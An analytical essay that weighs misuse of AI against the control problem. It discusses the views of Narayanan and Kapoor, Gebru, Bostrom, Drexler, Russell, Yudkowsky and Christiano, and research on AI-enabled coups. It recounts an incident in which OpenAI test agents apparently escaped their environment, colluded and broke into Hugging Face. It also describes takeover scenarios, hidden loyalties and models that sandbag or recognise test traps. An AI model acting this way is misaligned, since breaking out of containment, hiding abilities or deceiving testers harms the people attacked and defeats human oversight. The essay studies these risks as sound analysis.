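Putting the control problem first is a mistake only if human misuse is the larger problem. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, with people remaining in charge. They argue that if this is right, inequality, mass surveillance, job losses and the decline of the free press matter far more than a machine takeover, because these harms come from people and organisations using AI to advance their own interests.

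They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was always going to either hit or miss, and further measurements settled which. By contrast, no measurement we make now can settle whether a nuclear war will start in the next ten years.

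They doubt the paperclip story because of how organisations adopt technology. If a robot told to "get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible" starts stealing them, its owners will switch it off and redesign it, not give it a more important job. They acknowledge the objection that a clever machine might behave well until it had power, but they regard deception as an engineering problem and think better AI can also help detect it.

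The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from a group of forecasters, disputes that anyone can set speculative risks apart and then give them low priority. A small calculation supports the forecasters. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the true risk is zero and a 10% chance that it is 50%. The overall risk is

$$0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 50\% = 5\%$$

Somebody deciding today should take this as seriously as a well-understood 5% risk of the same disaster. But the distinction does affect the value of research. If a study could show which case we are in, in time to act on the answer, it makes sense to fund the study before funding drastic measures.

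### Who answers for what a machine does?

In the DAIR statement, Gebru and her co-authors also argue that talk of powerful digital minds deceives people about who is acting, and that accountability lies "not with the artifacts but with their builders". They want laws that make companies disclose their training data and model designs, and that hold companies accountable for what their products produce.

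Gebru and Torres went further in their 2024 paper *The TESCREAL Bundle*. The acronym covers seven movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they link to the effort to build artificial general intelligence. They argue that this effort is rooted in twentieth-century eugenics, and that it harms marginalised groups and centralises power "while using the language of 'safety'" to avoid accountability. In Mindplex Magazine's *Against Contractionism*, David Wood objects that the label caricatures a varied set of ideas and is used to blame everyone who holds any of them for the worst beliefs of the others.

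Even if the history is entirely correct, it doesn't show whether a superintelligence would obey its makers. Gebru and Torres' practical advice is more useful here. They urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, because people can then develop safety procedures for them. An engineer who knows what load a bridge must carry can test it with that load, but nobody can write a complete list of tests for a machine that is supposed to do everything. Yudkowsky might have agreed with this advice, since he distrusted tests for much the same reason.

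The early theory does not excuse builders either. Yudkowsky sorted failures into technical and philosophical ones, and both kinds were mistakes by the people who made the machine. If a company believes the control problem is so hard that even careful people fail at it, and builds the machine anyway, that belief makes the company more to blame rather than excusing it, since it knew what might happen.

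The critics disagree about how much builders can prevent. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that when a customer asks a model to write a persuasive email, the request does not show whether the customer is advertising or running a fraud. They would therefore put most defences outside the model, in email filters, web browsers and staff training. This weakens the case for holding a company accountable for every harmful use of its product, but not the case for disclosure. A company can still be held accountable for what it controls, such as whom it gives access to and how it trains its models.

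Critch and Russell offer a way to keep people in view without giving up on the control problem. Stuart Russell is himself a well-known writer on that problem, and had earlier treated humanity and its machines as if there were one of each. He and Andrew Critch now consider this insufficient. They borrow a method from safety engineers, who analyse a possible disaster by asking a series of questions that between them cover every case. Theirs are about who created the AI that does harm to a whole society:

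- **Is one identifiable group mainly accountable for creating it?** If not, they call the problem diffusion of responsibility.
- **Did the creators expect it to have a major effect on society?** If not, the harm was bigger than expected, as when something leaks from a laboratory.
- **Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk?** If not, it was worse than expected, as when a popular product creates a problem and solves it only for its own users.
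- **Did they intend to harm anyone?** If not, this is wilful indifference, such as accepting pollution or misinformation as a side effect of profit.
- **Were they acting for a government?** The answer separates weaponisation by states from weaponisation by criminals.

These questions are about an AI's creators, not what the machine is trying to do. A superintelligence that turned everyone into paperclips would fall under a different heading depending on what its makers had known, so "the AI did it" is not enough to classify the harm. The method has a gap for customers, since it is not obvious where to put a person who merely asks another company's chatbot for help with a murder.

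Critch and Russell also show where the DAIR principle runs out. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs from many companies reacted to one another and wiped more than a trillion dollars off American shares within minutes. No single builder had caused it. They imagine a much worse case, which they call the production web:

1. Companies adopt software that gives managers good advice, and soon the managers let it run their departments.
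2. Automated companies work faster and more cheaply, so companies that keep people in charge lose business and close.
3. Automated mines, builders, hauliers and factories trade mainly with each other, until they no longer need anything from people.
4. Auditors cannot follow what these companies are doing. By the time everyone agrees that they are using up farmland, water and oxygen, people depend on them too much to stop them.

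Control is lost here without a villain or a single superintelligence, and it might be hard to find anybody to sue. Critch and Russell conclude that regulators have to act early. They compare algorithms to food, in which small amounts of lead can harm a population without any diner noticing something wrong with a meal. After the flash crash, regulators introduced a remedy, circuit breakers that interrupt trading, without settling who was to blame.

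### "Rogue AI" at Hugging Face

When OpenAI and outside investigators published their reports on the Hugging Face break-in, Fortune ran a headline about a "rogue AI attack". The phrase is partly fair, because nobody had ordered the attack, but it suggests an AI that escaped control and leaves out the company operating it. A July headline in The Record had named OpenAI.

OpenAI's account is mostly about people's mistakes, including training that had sometimes rewarded cheating and the restart of the tests in July after warnings in June and July. OpenAI also accurately described the agents' actions as "misaligned" with their tasks, but a reader who saw only that description would not learn about the restart.

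The break-in was smaller than the society-wide harms Critch and Russell had in mind, but their questions are still useful. OpenAI was clearly the accountable group, it expected its models to have a major effect, and it did not intend to harm Hugging Face. It is less clear whether it expected a substantial risk. At the start, OpenAI knew that the models were good at breaking into computers but thought its closed environment would hold them, so the harm was worse than expected. That excuse is much weaker after the discoveries in June and July. Staff had fixed the gap they knew about and may have believed this was enough, which would make the restart negligent but not quite indifferent. The distinction matters because a company that made an honest mistake mainly needs better tests, while one that went ahead despite the risk may need a fine.

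So a company can describe a failure as misalignment and admit its own errors in the same report. The critics still have a point about the headline, and also about the evidence, because outsiders know about the June alert only through records that OpenAI held. This is a good argument for the compulsory disclosure that Gebru and her co-authors wanted.

### Obedient machines and ambitious people

The charge about power comes partly from within the field. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make it in Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (2025). They think the people most likely to use AI to seize a country are the leaders of advanced AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that it could happen even in an established democracy. They give three reasons why AI would make a coup easier:

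- Leaders could make a whole workforce of AI systems loyal to them alone.
- Somebody could give AI systems secret loyalties that are hard to detect.
- A few people could have exclusive access to the abilities that a coup requires.

At present even a dictator depends on other people, as a summary of *AI-enabled coups* explains. He needs soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government, and they can refuse. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people, and each has an independent 1% chance of refusing and raising the alarm. The chance that nobody does is

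$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.004\%$$

If obedient machines do the work of all but ten soldiers, the chance that none refuses rises to $0.99^{10}$, or about 90%. These figures exaggerate the difference, because real soldiers watch what the others do and a coup can survive a few refusals. But they show why replacing soldiers could matter more than arming them better.

The early writers also considered how people might misuse AI. Bostrom's 2002 list of disasters included a small group using the first superintelligence to rule the world, and Yudkowsky designed coherent extrapolated volition partly to give groups less reason to fight over the AI.

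Early writers on AI risk wrote much less about how someone inside a government or company might use AI to seize power, or how courts, parliaments and armies might stop them. Bostrom's two agency problems, for instance, leave out whether anyone else can trust the sponsor. This omission makes some sense if a superintelligence appears suddenly and no institution can resist it. Davidson and his co-authors focus on systems that merely surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons, strategy and hacking. Such systems could arrive earlier, while it still matters whether an army obeys.

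Technical work on control would help with part of the danger. A secret loyalty to a chief executive and a goal that nobody intended look much alike to an inspector, since in both cases the machine may behave perfectly until it has a chance to act on its hidden aim. A method that finds one could well find the other. Builders might also train AI systems to refuse to overthrow a government. A thousand copies of one model will probably all make the same choice, so their refusal would stop a plot more reliably than the refusal of a few soldiers. But inspecting for hidden goals does not help when a president openly gives orders to machines he legally controls and they obey. Preventing that requires laws about what anyone may order an AI to do.

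Someone who uses AI to attempt a coup also risks losing control of the AI. One reader of *AI-enabled coups* argued that an attempted coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power, because the plotters would have to trust the AI and could not easily use people to keep it in check. If this is right, a coup attempt is one of the likelier ways for people to lose control of AI. The same reader pointed out that a successful coup would be evidence of good alignment, since the AI would have taken over a country and then handed it to the person who asked.

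Narayanan and Kapoor also object that the usual remedy for runaway machines, keeping advanced AI in a few closely guarded laboratories, concentrates power, even though it may contain a superintelligence. They would rather make AI widely available and strengthen society's defences, though they accept that this could release a superintelligence if they are wrong about the technology. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026), they argued that restricting access to AI is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint, and that governments that fail to invest in defences may later have to take harsher and less effective measures.

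Wide availability would also do the most to help a terrorist who wants to design a virus. A coup becomes easier when one faction has abilities its opponents lack, but preventing that imbalance does not require giving those abilities to everyone. A government could keep a dangerous system under guard while giving courts, legislators and independent auditors their own access to it and the right to see what orders it has received.

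## How did the founding thinkers answer the turn toward misuse?

In 2019, a year after the malicious use report, three of the earlier writers published long works that gave human choices a large role. Nick Bostrom wrote about technologies that would let a few murderous people wreck civilisation. Eric Drexler argued that superintelligence need not be a machine with goals of its own, and Stuart Russell gave misuse a separate chapter in a book about control. By contrast, Eliezer Yudkowsky was arguing by 2025 that it hardly matters who builds a superintelligence, because the builder will die along with everyone else.

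### A black ball in the urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are helpful technologies, and grey ones do both good and harm. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, and Bostrom thinks this is mostly luck, because people cannot undo an invention.

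Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear bombs had not needed rare materials, and anyone could have caused a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Most people would never try it, but each person who did could destroy a city.

His hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely, unless people first change the conditions they live under. He describes three of these conditions:

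- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns.
- Countries have no reliable way to solve problems that require all of them to cooperate.
- People have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Some invented figures show how a few people could become decisive. Suppose that one person in ten million would use such a weapon in any given year. If only 10,000 specialists can make it, we should expect one attack in a thousand years. If a billion people can make it, we should expect 100 attacks a year, even though people are no more malicious. To keep successful attacks down to one a century, the police would have to stop 9,999 of every 10,000 attempts.

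Ordinary policing is not nearly reliable enough to stop everyone who might try to build a weapon of mass destruction. Bostrom imagines a system that might be, in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones and AI checks the recordings for signs that somebody is making such a weapon. He offers it as an illustration and recognises that a tyrant could abuse it.

Bostrom's 2019 paper, "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", is closer to a return to his first position than to a change of mind about AI. His 2002 list of extinction risks had already put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, for much the same reason. The 2019 paper is about destructive technology in general, and it sets a much lower bar for disaster than extinction, since the death of 15% of the world's population would count. Bostrom does not claim that the hypothesis is true, only that nobody has good grounds to be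 confident that it is false.

So the paper gives a strong reason to worry about misuse of weaker AI, without revising his view that control comes first for superintelligence. A system that could teach anyone to make a virus would give almost everybody access to a weapon that only a few thousand experts can make now.

Bostrom's recent work is mostly about who should build superintelligence, and when. In a 2025 paper on what he calls open global investment, he proposed that companies develop it under government rules and sell shares to investors worldwide. Foreigners who own part of a project have less reason to fear its success. Shared ownership might reduce conflict between people, but it would not make the machine easier to control.

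In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he asks how much risk people alive today should accept. In a simple example, they have about 40 years left to live, and a superintelligence that went well would raise this to about 1,400 by curing ageing. If $p$ is the chance that it kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy when

$$(1-p) \times 1{,}400 > 40$$

which is true for any $p$ below about 97%. This calculation leaves out future generations, whose loss was a central reason for worrying about extinction in his earlier work. His fuller models allow safety research to lower the risk over time. Many of them favour getting close to superintelligence quickly and then pausing briefly before using it fully. Such a pause makes most sense if control is the main danger, because it gives engineers time to correct the machine but does little to improve its owner's intentions.

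### Superintelligence without a superintelligent agent

Drexler warned about runaway replicators in 1986 and later decided that people abusing nanotechnology were the greater problem. He shifted his emphasis in a similar way on AI in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Bostrom's institute.

Drexler expected that people could get superhuman abilities from a large collection of services, each doing a limited job. To plan a railway, for instance, one service could propose routes, another could estimate their costs, and a third could look for mistakes. People would choose the route. Other services would design new services, so AI could improve very quickly without any single system with the goal of surviving or expanding.

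If Drexler is right, what people ask for matters most, and a government that asks for better weapons will get them. Drexler acknowledged that AI services bring many risks, including helping malicious people and speeding up weapons development. He accepted that somebody could still build a dangerous agent, but thought people could defend themselves with the highly capable services that would already be widespread.

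One objection is that customers want agents. A service that waits for a person at every step is slower than one that finishes the job alone, so companies have a reason to remove the person. By 2026 they were giving AI agents long tasks with little supervision.

Drexler's safety case also depends on preventing AI systems from colluding. He thought developers could do this, for example by using systems that differ from one another and have no shared history. In 2022 Yudkowsky rejected such schemes, arguing that sufficiently advanced systems could strike bargains by reasoning about each other's code. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked together without needing this kind of reasoning. They hardly met Drexler's conditions, since OpenAI had trained its main model to cooperate, but OpenAI's failure to keep them apart suggests that his conditions are harder to meet than he expected.

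### Russell works on both

Russell campaigned against misuse while working on control. He signed the 2015 letter against autonomous weapons, and in 2017 he helped the Future of Life Institute make *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which tiny drones recognise people's faces and kill them. He argues that one person could launch a million weapons that choose their own targets, whereas a million rifles are of little use without a huge number of soldiers to fire them. Such drones need not be very intelligent, and making them more obedient would not help their victims.

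Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) has one chapter on misuse, including surveillance and autonomous weapons, and another on machines too intelligent to control. For the control problem, he proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want, so that they have a reason to accept correction.

Suppose that a robot is considering an action. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance that it does 20 worth of damage. If the robot simply acts, the expected value is

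$$0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 20 = -2$$

If the robot switches itself off, the value is 0. If it announces its plan and lets the owner switch it off whenever the action would be harmful, the expected value is $0.6 \times 10 = 6$. The robot therefore does best by letting the owner switch it off, provided it is unsure whether the action would be harmful and the owner can recognise a harmful action.

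Russell acknowledges that a criminal has no reason to build a machine this way. He could work on both the control problem and misuse without ranking them because they need different remedies. A better design might solve the control problem, but only laws and treaties can deal with people who don't want it.

### "Everyone, everywhere on Earth"

In 2022 Yudkowsky published a long numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, and malicious users were not among them. He had careless builders in mind. His recurring example was Facebook's AI laboratory, which he imagined destroying the world six months after a more careful rival held back.

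Like Bostrom's hypothesis, this argument depends on a dangerous ability spreading. Yudkowsky guessed that two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others could too. Bostrom's bomb is dangerous because one of the many people who could make it may want a catastrophe. Yudkowsky thought any of his developers might cause one, because none would know how to control what they had built. He concluded that the first careful team would have to use its AI to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one.

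His standard for success was deliberately low. He would accept a powerful AI that did this job with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he would consider alignment solved if anyone survived. An AI that obeyed a dictator could easily meet that standard. The forum post *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?* uses the same definition of "safe". Its author prefers not to call the work "AI safety", partly because people take that to mean building a harmless but useless machine.

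By March 2024 Yudkowsky was complaining that the phrase "AI safety" covered too much. He told the journalist Reed Albergotti, in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (2024), that "having AIs not kill everyone" needed a different name from making sure that banks' AIs lend fairly. He guessed that researchers on bias were broadening the term to stop work on preventing extinction. Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House's blueprint for an AI bill of rights, disagreed. She said that work on AI safety had always used a broad definition, and that Britain's new institute had tried to narrow it. Yudkowsky's better argument is that different problems need different thinking, which applies to misuse as well as to bias.

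In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue that if any group builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die", whatever the group's intentions. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, describes the book's long story about an AI called Sable, which steals a copy of itself and later starts a pandemic. Intelligence agencies detect Sable's cyberattacks but blame human hackers.

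In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page in the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares still argue from indifference. They say the most likely outcome is that a smarter-than-human AI uses up the Earth for some purpose of its own. On another page, *Keep the Coalition Large*, they ask people who worry about deepfakes or robotic weapons to work on those problems separately, because every extra demand would drive away some supporters of a ban on superintelligence. They point to the Cold War, when each side regarded the other as a terrible threat and still cooperated to avoid nuclear war. Someone could accept this political advice and still believe that misuse is the larger danger.

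The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* also calls "Aligned to whom?" a thorny question, and argues that development has to stop whatever the answer is. That is a sensible reply if nobody can align a superintelligence, but it postpones the most important political question about the machine if somebody soon can.

Astral Codex Ten's review of the book criticised people who say the real danger is humans misusing AI, arguing that superintelligence could be dangerous too. That is fair, but the same criticism applies to anyone who dismisses misuse because superintelligence is worse.

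MIRI's governance researchers give misuse more room. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list it as one of four core risks, alongside loss of control, war and lock-in. Lock-in means that harmful conditions, such as a worldwide dictatorship, become permanent. They rate each risk in four possible futures, though they speak for their own team and not for MIRI as a whole:

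| What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries build the means to halt dangerous AI, and eventually use it | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| The American government races to build superintelligence | High | Low | High | High |
| Governments mostly leave companies alone | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Rival states threaten to sabotage each other's projects | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

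They call loss of control the default outcome of building superintelligence soon, so they keep Yudkowsky's ranking of the control problem ahead of misuse. But their misuse category covers only some of the harm people might do with an obedient machine. It includes terrorists and careless users, but they would class a ruler who used AI to make his power permanent under lock-in.

The American project in the table keeps AI away from terrorists, so its risk of misuse is low. But the project does not make the AI easier to control, and the race leaves less time to learn how to control it. A government that judged its policy only by misuse would therefore greatly overestimate how much safer it had made people.

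*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, also includes misuse by malicious people among the risks that justify a halt. By May 2026, MIRI was clearly not hiding the strategic value of superintelligence. Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that month that a vastly superhuman AI would in principle probably give its holder a decisive advantage over everyone else.

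### From alignment research to government testing

Paul Christiano, who is from a younger generation than the others, led early research at OpenAI on training AI with human feedback. He left in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, whose testers examined GPT-4 before its release and later became METR. In April 2024 the American government put him in charge of AI safety at its new AI Safety Institute. His job was to design and run tests of advanced models, especially for abilities that matter to national security, which extended his work from the control problem to misuse.

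His forecasts help explain the move. In April 2023 he estimated an 11% chance that an AI takeover would kill most people within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI. He gave a 9% chance that most people would die in that period for other reasons, such as war or terrorism. These numbers are guesses, but they are similar enough that anyone who accepts them has little reason to work on one danger and ignore the other.

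Christiano also expected AI to improve more gradually than Yudkowsky did, which would give testers time to learn from the problems weaker systems caused.

In October 2023 Christiano wrote about company policies that tie precautions to test results. He thought a long, well-enforced worldwide pause would reduce the risk more than these policies if the world could unite behind one. Since the world had not, he supported good company policies as a step that could make effective regulation easier.

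### What does a passed test prove?

Supporters of misuse tests hope these tests will create inspectors, laws and habits that people can later use against loss of control. Critics fear that a company will pass the tests and conclude that its model is under control.

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), the MIRI researchers Barnett and Thiergart made the critics' case in detail. They accepted that tests can in principle measure the risk of misuse, as long as testers are better than attackers at drawing out a model's abilities. Testers may have a version of the model that never refuses, and permission to train it further. But if somebody steals the model or its makers publish it, attackers get nearly the same advantages. Barnett and Thiergart thought the tests of 2024 were not good enough even for misuse.

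In one of their examples, GPT-4 Turbo succeeded only 5% of the time when tested on exploiting a common kind of software flaw. Other researchers then gave the same model better tools and instructions, and it exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. Anyone relying on the first test would have thought the model nearly harmless at this task.

Testing for misalignment is harder than testing for misuse. To judge misuse, testers only have to find the abilities that human attackers could find, but a misaligned model might be better than any human at using its own abilities, and might hide them. Testers can set a trap in which the model seems able to do harm unnoticed, but good behaviour proves little, because the model may have recognised the trap.

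Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that companies can rely on milder abilities to give early warning of dangerous ones, because both might appear together.

Whether a weak test does any harm depends on what people do after a model passes. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model always causes a catastrophe unless the company takes precautions, which halve the risk. With no test and full precautions, the risk is 10%. Now suppose that the company tests every model and cancels any that fail:

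| Share of dangerous models that the test catches | Risk if the company keeps its precautions | Risk if it drops them after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 2% |
| 10% | 9% | 18% |

Dropping precautions after a good test still leaves people much safer than they were without a test, but dropping them after a poor test nearly doubles the original risk. A thorough test for misuse might resemble the first row, and a test for misalignment the second. False assurance is most likely when a company calls a model "safe" because it passed a misuse test, and then relaxes precautions that also guarded against misalignment.

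Barnett and Thiergart still want companies to run tests. They recommend outside auditors with the same access as the company's own staff, and cautious limits at which development must stop. They add that test results can give governments something definite to discuss when deciding on rules. Supporters of testing hope to build much of this. The two sides still disagree about whether passing the tests should ever be enough to let a company continue.

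All of these arguments were in print before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and the incident gives some support to each side. A test of what attackers might do with the models gave the agents the opportunity to break in. Barnett and Thiergart had warned that a powerful misaligned model could cause a disaster during training or internal use, before its makers decided whether to release it.

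But within about six weeks METR published an account of what the agents had done and why. Its staff could do this because they had spent years learning to test models and had good relations with the companies. The weakness was that OpenAI could have refused to let them in. A law about misuse would not help much unless it also gave inspectors access to training and internal tests.

Institutions focused on misuse can also prepare for the wrong problem. Their officials will want to keep models away from thieves and dangerous customers, and might move all advanced AI into one secret government project. Barnett and Scher prefer an "off switch", their term for the laws, inspectors and technical means to stop dangerous AI work anywhere in the world. They want governments to build it before agreeing to use it. They recommend it even to people who doubt that AI will escape control, because the same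 monitoring would help against terrorism. Concern about misuse could therefore lead governments to build much of what a halt would require.

Campaigners have had a similar argument about public opinion. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes an old fear that worries about jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance would crowd extinction risk out of legislation. It suggests that these worries may instead help get extinction risk onto the agenda. This is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky and Soares's advice to keep such issues separate, but both approaches could be useful at different times, since ordinary worries may bring people into the campaign, while a treaty that many governments have to sign may need to leave most of those worries out.

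Kraus thinks visible harm, such as bioterrorism, might come before superintelligence and lead governments to act. Yudkowsky and Soares answer in their supplement that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks". They allow that warnings may come, but say people must prepare now to use them. A government frightened by a biological attack would probably act within weeks, and it would have to rely on whatever inspectors, laws and plans it already had.
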